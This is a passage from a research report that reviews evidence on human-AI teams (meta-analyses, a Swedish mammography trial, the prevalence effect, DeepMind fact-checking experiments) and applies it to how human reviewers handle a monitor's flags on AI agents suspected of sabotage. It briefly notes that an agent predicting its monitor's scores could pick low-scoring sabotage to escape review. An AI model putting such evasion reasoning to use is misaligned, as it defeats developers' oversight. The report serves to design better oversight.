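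### Why teams lose to a better AI

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In the hotel-review task, people working with the AI beat people alone but not the AI alone. In the other task, people matched photographs of birds to ten species, and the team beat both people alone and the AI alone.

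| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The two tasks are a good comparison because they used the same design. Each participant judged 30 items, with answers from a mock AI whose errors the researchers had fixed in advance. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two problem groups. In the hotel task, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and in the bird task, they were two pairs of similar species. Some participants saw only the AI's answers. Others also saw a warning on each problem item, stating how often the AI was wrong on items like it. The team scores of 69% and 90% come from the participants who saw the warnings, and the bird team beat both people alone and the AI alone only with the warnings.

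These numbers don't fit the proposed explanation very well. People gained more from the AI's help on hotel reviews (14 percentage points) than on birds (9). The hotel team still fell short of the AI because the AI started 18 points ahead of the people. Across the whole pool, augmentation was also larger when the AI was better than people (+0.74) than when people were better (+0.40). A better AI gives people more to gain from following it, but the team must also score higher to beat it. That could produce much of the split between gains and losses even if people were equally good at deciding when to trust the AI in both cases.

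People did use the AI poorly in the hotel task, though. The warnings told participants how accurate the AI was on each problem group, 40% for one and 20% for the other. Because a review is either real or fake, reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about hotel reviews could have followed the AI on the ordinary reviews, reversed it on the problem ones, and got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants did no better on the problem reviews with the warnings than without them, and gained mainly by following the AI more often on the ordinary reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who doubted the AI's answer didn't know whether to override it.

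In the bird task, the warnings worked on one of the problem pairs, two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI at all. They could tell the birds apart but followed the AI anyway. With a warning, they relied on their own judgment again. A warning seems to help most when people can judge the case for themselves, so its value depends on how accurate they are on the cases the AI gets wrong. Comparing their average score with the AI's gives only a rough guide to that accuracy.

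A third task in the same study points the same way. People who sorted satellite images were right about 90% of the time alone, far ahead of the AI's 73%, yet the AI's help made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues note that there was little left to improve, and that participants noticed the AI's mistakes without any warning. Being better than the AI protected them from its errors but didn't produce synergy. (These are small experiments, with about 25 crowdworkers in each condition of each task.)

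Dividing the work in advance should help if people's choices about when to trust the AI are part of the problem, because it removes those choices. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis tried this. In one, physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on particular features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without that feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, an AI estimated whether it or a person was more likely to be right about each image, and passed on the images where the estimate favored the person. Together they reached 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote by themselves.

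In the first two of these experiments, the AI was a better judge than the humans, but the team still did better than the AI alone. The average over all three is +0.22, but its interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, so the experiments show only that weaker human judges can help a stronger AI, not how often they do.

### Practice with feedback

Most of the pooled experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger and colleagues recorded how each study in the 74 papers was set up. The typical study had a single session of 30 items, with no practice round, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which people learned the correct answer during the main task. These supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

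Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.4, which means the data fit the idea that feedback matters 2.4 times as well as the idea that it doesn't. This is weak evidence, and they call it tentative.

Feedback made a clearer difference when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. With explanations, average synergy was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, and a Bayes factor of 21 gives strong evidence of a difference. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Explanations may make an AI's answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people may need to see some outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. The 2024 analysis may have found that explanations made no difference because it averaged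 over studies with and without feedback.

The stronger result, for feedback and explanations together, comes from only 24 effect sizes in four papers, and its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48, so it doesn't establish a gain. No experiment in the pool gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or ones where people were stronger. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding the other recorded features to their model one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction each time. But they say the result is correlational and that only experiments that vary feedback directly could show that it causes the gain.

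Their other criticism is that almost all of these studies report a single average over the whole session, which hides any improvement during it. In the hotel review task, for example, participants given warnings became more accurate by about 0.6 percentage points per review, according to the trend line Cabrera and colleagues fitted. A line with that slope and an average of 69% would end at about 78%, above the AI's 73%. This is a rough calculation from a small group, but it suggests that a team can be less accurate than the AI on average over 30 items and more accurate by the end. These participants were not told whether their answers were right, so they presumably learned from the warnings.

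Berger and colleagues found that, in three studies that published their data item by item, people came to follow a better AI more closely only when they had useful signals about its reliability.

### What participants were told

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. An experimenter can't say that people decided badly without having given them enough information to decide well. Participants need to know what could be true, what they can choose, how each kind of mistake will be scored, and enough about how likely each possibility is. Suppose people have to decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed, with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. If they don't know how common delays are and can't work out the odds another way, even a perfectly rational person can't tell when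 to follow the AI.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The standard applied to 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in all conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also scored answers by one rule and rewarded participants by another. Participants paid a flat fee, for example, can't know how much worse the researchers consider a miss than a false alarm.

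In some cases participants had enough information, but it was inaccurate. Most often, researchers had told people how accurate the AI was in earlier tests, then showed them items on which its accuracy was different. In the hotel and bird experiments, participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of their items. Everyone who saw the AI's answers was given the same figure, so comparisons between them are fair. But if participants trusted the AI too much, that was partly because they had been told it was more accurate than it was.

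This objection doesn't change the measured losses. If a team scored 69% and the AI 73%, the AI did better, regardless of what the participants were told. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised study can still show that one arrangement worked better than another. They object to concluding from the teams' worse results that people are bad at using AI. A developer can tell reviewers how often the monitor is right on flagged cases and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and reviewers with that information may do better than the participants in these studies. We don't know how much better, and for real sabotage the developer doesn't know the base rate either.

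### Newer experiments with language models

The 2024 analysis only includes papers up to mid-2023, and most of the AI systems in it were not language models. The same researchers have since published a second analysis that covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

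The pattern was the same with generative AI. People using it did better than people alone, by +0.53. Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those the team did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the difference to −0.20. The two analyses differ too much to conclude that teams are getting worse from this −0.35 and the other analysis's −0.23. But teams seemed to be improving in 2022 and 2023, and that improvement has not carried over to generative AI.

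*AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This agrees with the three older experiments on dividing the work, but it is exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They also warn that studies with divided work may differ in other ways.

To look for mistakes in the automated pipeline, the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, from a different developer, checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. These checks are small, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that models from different families may still make similar errors. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of its experiments probably used models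 much weaker than current ones.

Some individual studies do find synergy with language models. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, yet people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. The paper attributes the gains to a skill at drawing information out of the AI, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. Most participants in the 2024 pool couldn't question the AI, which gave them a fixed answer to accept or reject. A reviewer who can ask a monitor why it flagged a command, and then check the log, is closer to the people in the newer study.

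According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The AI usually helped the clinicians, but the teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

### What carries over to monitoring

Judging whether an agent misbehaved is a decision task, usually with a yes-or-no answer, and the AI monitor will often be better at it than the human reviewers. In the 2024 pool, average synergy was −0.53 for yes-or-no tasks and −0.54 for tasks where the AI was better than the humans. These two losses can't be added together, because many of the same experiments are in both groups. If a developer shows reviewers the monitor's verdict on every case and lets them make the final decision, the developer should therefore expect a worse result than the monitor would get alone. The exception is when there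 is specific evidence that these reviewers are better than the monitor or are good at spotting its mistakes.

That prediction applies to assisted review, the arrangement used in more than 95% of the pooled results, and only partly to escalation. In escalation, a reviewer who opens a flagged case knows that the monitor found it suspicious, much as the participants in these experiments knew the AI's answer. The reviewer may uphold false flags out of over-reliance or dismiss true ones out of under-reliance, but can make these errors only on flagged cases. Average accuracy doesn't show how often either error occurs.

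The pooled losses are even weaker evidence about the either-flags rule, because a reviewer who judges without seeing the monitor's output can't over-rely on it. The evidence also mostly doesn't cover routing by confidence, although the image experiment in which the AI handed over selected cases suggests that routing can work when the AI is the better judge overall.

Measuring accuracy also leaves out much of what monitoring is for. A referee for Nature Human Behaviour made this objection to an early version of the 2024 paper, according to the journal's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes settings because they fear rare errors, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. A measure of average performance would miss the benefit of preventing those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published paper, saying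 it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very damaging errors even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are bad. The monitor alone catches 6 and raises 10 false alarms. With a reviewer, the team catches 9 and raises 30 false alarms. The team makes 31 errors instead of 14, so accuracy falls from 98.6% to 96.9%, and the team would score worse in a pooled analysis of accuracy. But because it catches three more bad cases with 20 more false alarms, a developer who thinks a missed case is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the team, unless the monitor could catch as many by lowering its threshold.

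The referee assumed that human supervision protects against the rare, costly cases, but the pooled averages can't confirm or refute this. People could just as well become careless when bad cases are rare. The experiments behind the averages were also short and artificial. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online studies in which people had only one task. If 1% of cases were bad, a reviewer who saw 30 cases would most likely not see a bad one.

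If the tentative findings on feedback are right, monitoring has a further disadvantage. Participants in an experiment can learn the correct answer as soon as they respond, but a reviewer who dismisses a real case of sabotage usually doesn't find out, because the agent carries on and the damage may stay hidden. Reviewers are more likely to find out whether a flag was right if they uphold it, because somebody then investigates. They therefore learn about false alarms much more often than about misses. A reviewer who dismisses 99 false flags and one true one may think all 100 dismissals were correct and conclude that flags can safely be dismissed.

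Many monitors give a written reason for their score, which could make things worse if reviewers get no feedback, because explanations without feedback were associated with performance losses in the pooled experiments. A developer could provide this feedback by planting cases with known answers among the real ones and telling reviewers immediately when they get one wrong. The developer could also use the planted cases to measure how many true flags reviewers uphold. However, reviewers would mainly practise on the kinds of sabotage the developer thought to plant, and the evidence that such practice produces synergy is still only correlational.

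## Evidence from medical and security screening

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners search for rare targets all day, often with a machine's help, and a miss can be fatal. Their work resembles monitoring AI more than the short sessions in most of the pooled experiments do. Breast cancer screening was also studied in a large randomised trial in everyday practice.

### The Swedish mammography trial

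In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

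According to an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the radiologists knew the AI's risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images once without the marks. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, but they always made the final decision.

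The table combines the final results with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
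| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group had the same false-alarm rate with 44% fewer readings, and its higher catch rate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). The difference in cancers found between screenings could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more, so the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

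The catch rate counts a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the extra ones probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some may be dangerous cancers found early, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial's reports didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so we can't tell from them how many were of each kind.

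Radiologists in the trial did better with AI than without it, which shows augmentation. The trial can't show synergy because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

The interim figures, which cover about 40,000 women in the AI-supported group, allow a rough estimate of how many cancers the AI would have found alone. The radiologists called back 861 women, of whom 244 had cancer. Calling back only the 490 women with the highest scores would have found 136 of those cancers, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Calling back all 2,875 women who scored 10 would have found 208, at about 6.7%. So at the radiologists' false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the AI alone would have found between 136 and 208 of the 244. This suggests synergy, but the comparison favours the radiologists because only the women they called back had further tests. The 244 therefore leave out any cancer that the AI scored highly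 and the radiologists dismissed.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) does test an AI working alone. Google's system read 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services and caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. Its false-alarm rate was 5.7%, against the radiologist's 4.8%. These catch rates are lower than the Swedish ones probably in part because the follow-up lasted 39 months, which gave missed cancers longer to appear. If AI now judges mammograms better than a single radiologist, mammography is the kind of task on which human-AI teams in the pooled experiments tended to do worse than the AI alone.

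Hiding the AI's result from the radiologists can also work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination above a set AI score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than conventional double reading. It resembles the either-flags rule with an extra human check on the flags, but this study, too, compared it with radiologists alone, not with the AI alone.

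### Why a better AI didn't help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how radiologists use an AI's output. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. In one version of the experiment, the radiologists judged the same patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the correct answers.

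The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Their training on the AI included figures on its accuracy and 50 example cases, so Hullman and colleagues' criticism about poorly informed participants applies less here.

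The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when it was confident that a disease was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident that the disease was absent, correctly in most cases, do worse.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. They describe a radiologist's estimate as

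log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The AI's evidence is how many times likelier its output would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1 and count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version of the model, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

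Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If the output is all new evidence, the estimate should rise to about 69%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to about 34%. If the output instead reflects only a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, the estimate should stay at 20%, but it still rises to about 34%. The same weighting therefore makes people underreact to new evidence from the AI and overreact to evidence they have already counted.

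Underweighting alone would only have reduced the gains. Agarwal and colleagues show that the losses occur only with the second error, the double-counting that Amin and colleagues' model predicts.

Given these errors, it was best for most patients if either the radiologist or the AI decided alone, and rarely best if the radiologist decided with the AI's help. This matters for routing by confidence, which sends people the cases where the AI is unsure. A developer who routes cases this way might do better to hide the monitor's score from reviewers. Another remedy, which Moehring suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, is to give people a slightly weaker AI that uses information they don't have.

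The experiment is a limited guide to monitoring, partly because the AI was an image classifier from 2019 and was at a disadvantage: the specialists who set the correct answers had seen the clinical history. Working out what an agent was trying to do from its commands may also be more like diagnosing a patient from a written case than finding a shadow on an X-ray. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases in which physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a colonoscopy trial, by contrast, an AI that pointed out possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. Pointing to a spot that a doctor can inspect seems to help more than offering a conclusion, although two trials in different fields can't establish that.

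### The prevalence effect

Screening found cancer in only about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women in the Swedish trial. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

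Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (Hedges' g = 1.80, a very large effect), so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items didn't reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect in a fairly easy search task.

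When targets are rare, any given suspicion is less likely to be right, so a higher threshold is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. It becomes a problem when a miss is far more harmful. In the earlier escalation example, a reviewer who upheld 80% of true flags was useful and one who upheld 60% was not. Rarity could lower the first reviewer's rate to 60%, and that reviewer would then no longer be useful unless they also rejected enough extra false flags to compensate.

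The rarity of real cases in ordinary screening also makes laboratory results a poor guide to performance on the job. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists judged 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 33%. The radiologists who first read the same images in ordinary screening had caught 61%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Part of the difference may be because no patient's treatment depended on the study. When the radiologists in the study also saw an AI's output, their catch rate fell to 75% and their false-alarm rate to 14%. The AI's settings came from ordinary screening, so its output moved the radiologists closer to the stricter standard used there for flagging an image. A test of human reviewers in which half the work is sabotage and half is harmless could mislead in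 the same way.

Under escalation, the reviewer sees only flagged cases, so the prevalence of misbehavior among them equals the monitor's precision, not the base rate in all traffic. A more precise monitor should therefore make its reviewers more willing to uphold a flag. The Swedish trial used this effect deliberately. About one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 showed cancer, compared with one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the score to search harder where cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms where it wasn't.

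Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people were told after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback was tentatively associated with better teamwork in the pooled human-AI experiments, but the prevalence studies suggest this may not hold where almost every case is harmless.

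### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to examine alerts less carefully after many false ones. It overlaps with the prevalence effect, but it develops over a shift or over months, whereas the prevalence effect can appear within a single laboratory session. As a precaution, radiologists in the Swedish trial were shown marks on only about 30% of examinations, because marks on every image could distract them or lead to false alarms.

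Long-term hospital records show that reviewers can also become more willing to accept an AI's findings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The agreement rates are consistent with both explanations, though patient deaths didn't change.

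This study doesn't rule out alert fatigue in settings where most alerts are false. Overall, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings, so a typical alert was worth their time. The flags that reach reviewers at AI developers are often much less reliable, and in those cases a reviewer who dismisses flags out of habit would usually be right.

It may even be rational for reviewers to be careless. In the Wharton discussion, Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations, argues that the better an AI becomes, the more a firm has to pay people to inspect its work carefully, because they know they will rarely find an error. Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study only compared results before and after,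 so something else may have caused the drop.

### Planted test cases

Airports already plant false targets to test their screeners. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose scores fall too low have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked whether such tests also help people find real targets.

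In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar Ls. Each student did two parts, in either order. One part had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and the other added 50 extra displays that came with feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the others, which raised the overall share of targets to 25%. The students caught more of the real targets when the planted ones were present, and their false-alarm rate stayed below about 2%.

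However, when people searched for two different letters, planting one mainly helped them find that letter. Eye-tracking suggested that the planted targets drew attention towards similar shapes and didn't make people search more thoroughly. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback alone. Planting cases of deleted log files may therefore make reviewers better at noticing deleted log files but no better at noticing a subtle change to training data.

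Chen and Howe had less success with a more ambitious scheme, which compared two people reading each image with one person reading it among many planted targets, for the same total workload. The planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 70 planted images for every 100 real ones. In the experiment with more realistic images, people caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve. An earlier baggage experiment that inserted short runs of frequent targets had the same result, but later studies with cervical cancer specialists and professional baggage screeners found some improvement in this ability.

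Planted cases are therefore fairly reliable at getting reviewers to flag more, but less reliable at improving their judgment. If the aim is only to flag more, lowering the monitor's threshold may take less effort. Planted cases can still be used to measure how many true flags reviewers uphold, even if they have no training effect.

### How AI agents differ from tumours

The human weaknesses in these studies should also appear in AI monitoring, because they don't depend on what reviewers are looking for. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the monitor can double-count evidence, just as a radiologist does with an X-ray, and reviewers will probably be reluctant to flag sabotage when it is rare. Extra information should help here too. A human reviewer can ask an employee what they told the agent to do, which may be as useful as a patient's clinical history.

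The gains are less certain to carry over to AI monitoring, because tumours don't adapt to the screener. The Swedish trial could safely give most mammograms a single reading because so few cancers had low scores. In the interim figures, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7. An agent that could predict its monitor's scores might choose the kinds of sabotage that score low, and those cases would get the least human attention. Baggage screening is closer to AI monitoring in this respect, since smugglers also adapt, but the experiments used targets that didn't adapt.

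Radiologists also work faster and get far more practice than reviewers of AI agents. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour, and most of the radiologists in the trial read at least 5,000 a year. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each transcript reads 12 an hour, and long transcripts may take much longer.

A suspected cancer usually leads to a biopsy, which confirms it or rules it out, and many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and appear in a cancer registry. This is how the Swedish researchers could count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. A developer may be able to see from an agent's logs what it did but not whether it meant to do harm, and well-hidden sabotage may never be discovered. The developer therefore can't calculate a catch rate for sabotage in real traffic by waiting two years, and has to estimate it from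 staged cases.

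## Experiments on checking AI statements for errors

Fact-checking is closer to monitoring than mammography is, because the human reviewer and the AI checker both judge text that an AI has written. Researchers can also find out which statements were false, so they can score people, AI and each combination of the two against the same correct answers. A group at Google DeepMind and a group of economists have done this. In both groups' experiments, people were less accurate than the AI overall, but the combination was more accurate than the AI alone when people judged only the statements the AI was unsure about.

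### Routing by confidence at Google DeepMind

The fact-checking data mentioned earlier, in which routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, come from experiments that Google DeepMind researchers published in October 2025. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers the company's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Reviewers saw the whole answer but judged only one sentence in it. Three trained fact-checkers from a separate pool also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as the correct answer.

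The AI checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for or against them, and quoted the most relevant passages. It then reasoned about each claim and called the sentence accurate only if every claim was accurate.

To measure the AI checker's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with badly formatted output, which left about 33 on average. The checker's final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. If 27 of 33 runs called a sentence inaccurate, for example, the final verdict was "inaccurate" with 82% confidence. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

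The human reviewers were online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, and about five of them judged each sentence. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's verdict otherwise.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
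|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The first row follows from the other two. The AI got about 1,513 of the 1,638 confident cases right, and people got about 200 of the other 280 right. Together that makes 1,713 of 1,918, or 89.3%. The AI alone would have got about 169 of the 280, so people added roughly 30 correct answers. In general,

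gain = share of cases routed to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases),

which here is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points.

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell by only 11 points from sentences the AI was confident about to those it was unsure about, while the AI's fell by 32. This is why sending the unsure sentences to people improved accuracy. The gain was small because the AI was unsure about only one sentence in seven.

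Some of the gain also came from pooling several people's answers. In a second round of the experiment, individual reviewers got 67.3% of the 280 sentences right. With one reviewer per sentence, routing would therefore have reached about 88.7% accuracy, a gain of 1 point instead of 1.6.

### What reviewers see

In that second round, the researchers tested whether the AI could also help the reviewers with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of people. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotations the AI had picked out as evidence. A fourth saw a "debate", meaning two complete write-ups by the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The remaining six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

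Only the search results with evidence made reviewers significantly more accurate on the 280 sentences, raising their accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This could be due to chance, because it was one of nine such comparisons. If the comparisons had been independent and no display had made any difference, the chance of at least one result this strong would have been almost one in five. Reviewers were also significantly more accurate with this display than with the debate or the verdicts with confidence, but its advantage over the other displays was not significant.

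The differences are clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| What reviewers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

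The researchers measured under-reliance as how often reviewers were wrong when the AI was right. They measured over-reliance as how much less accurate reviewers were with the AI's help than without it when the AI was wrong. Reviewers who saw the reasoning and verdicts had the least under-reliance, misjudging only 14% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly. But they also had the most over-reliance, losing about 16 percentage points of accuracy where the AI was wrong. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, which may be why the pooled experiments showed no average effect of explanations.

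Evidence alone avoided that trade-off, helping significantly where the AI was right and doing no significant harm where it was wrong. One reason may be that the quotations were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers sorted cases only by the final verdict, so they couldn't tell how often this happened.

Showing the AI's verdict alone didn't cause significant over-reliance, but showing it with either a confidence figure or reasoning did. The interface displayed warnings in several places that the AI could be wrong, but these evidently weren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

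The debate and the plain search results neither helped nor harmed, and reviewers may have ignored them. The debate was twice as long as any other display, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as a method. Every kind of help slowed reviewers, and search results alone slowed them the most.

In a further test, reviewers who got at least 80% right earned double their hourly pay. Unassisted reviewers did better with this bonus on offer on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% right, compared with 61.4% without it), but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Evidence no longer gave a significant improvement with the bonus.

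Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point change on questions where it was wrong could have been due to chance. A second judge is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, and people didn't become reliably better at that, although they weren't misled on average.

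The table gives a rough estimate of when a developer should show reviewers the AI's verdict. If the accuracy in each column stayed the same, reviewers would be more accurate with the AI's reasoning and verdict than with evidence alone only where the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases they saw. Routing by confidence makes that threshold harder to reach, because it sends reviewers the cases where the AI is most often wrong.

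Escalation can be worse, because every case that reaches the reviewer comes with the same verdict, "suspicious", and that verdict can often be wrong. In the first example in this report, the monitor's precision was 29%, meaning that only 29% of its flags were correct. If the monitor wrote a persuasive case for each flag, the reviewer would be reading a case for the wrong answer most of the time. A developer could instead show the reviewer the commands that the monitor found suspicious, copied exactly from the log, without its argument. The reviewer would still know that the monitor had flagged the case, unless the developer mixed in some cases that it hadn't flagged.

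### Practice changes the result

The DeepMind researchers then combined the two methods. They reopened the evidence version of the task to everyone in their pool to collect enough answers for majority votes. When the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and reviewers with evidence decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

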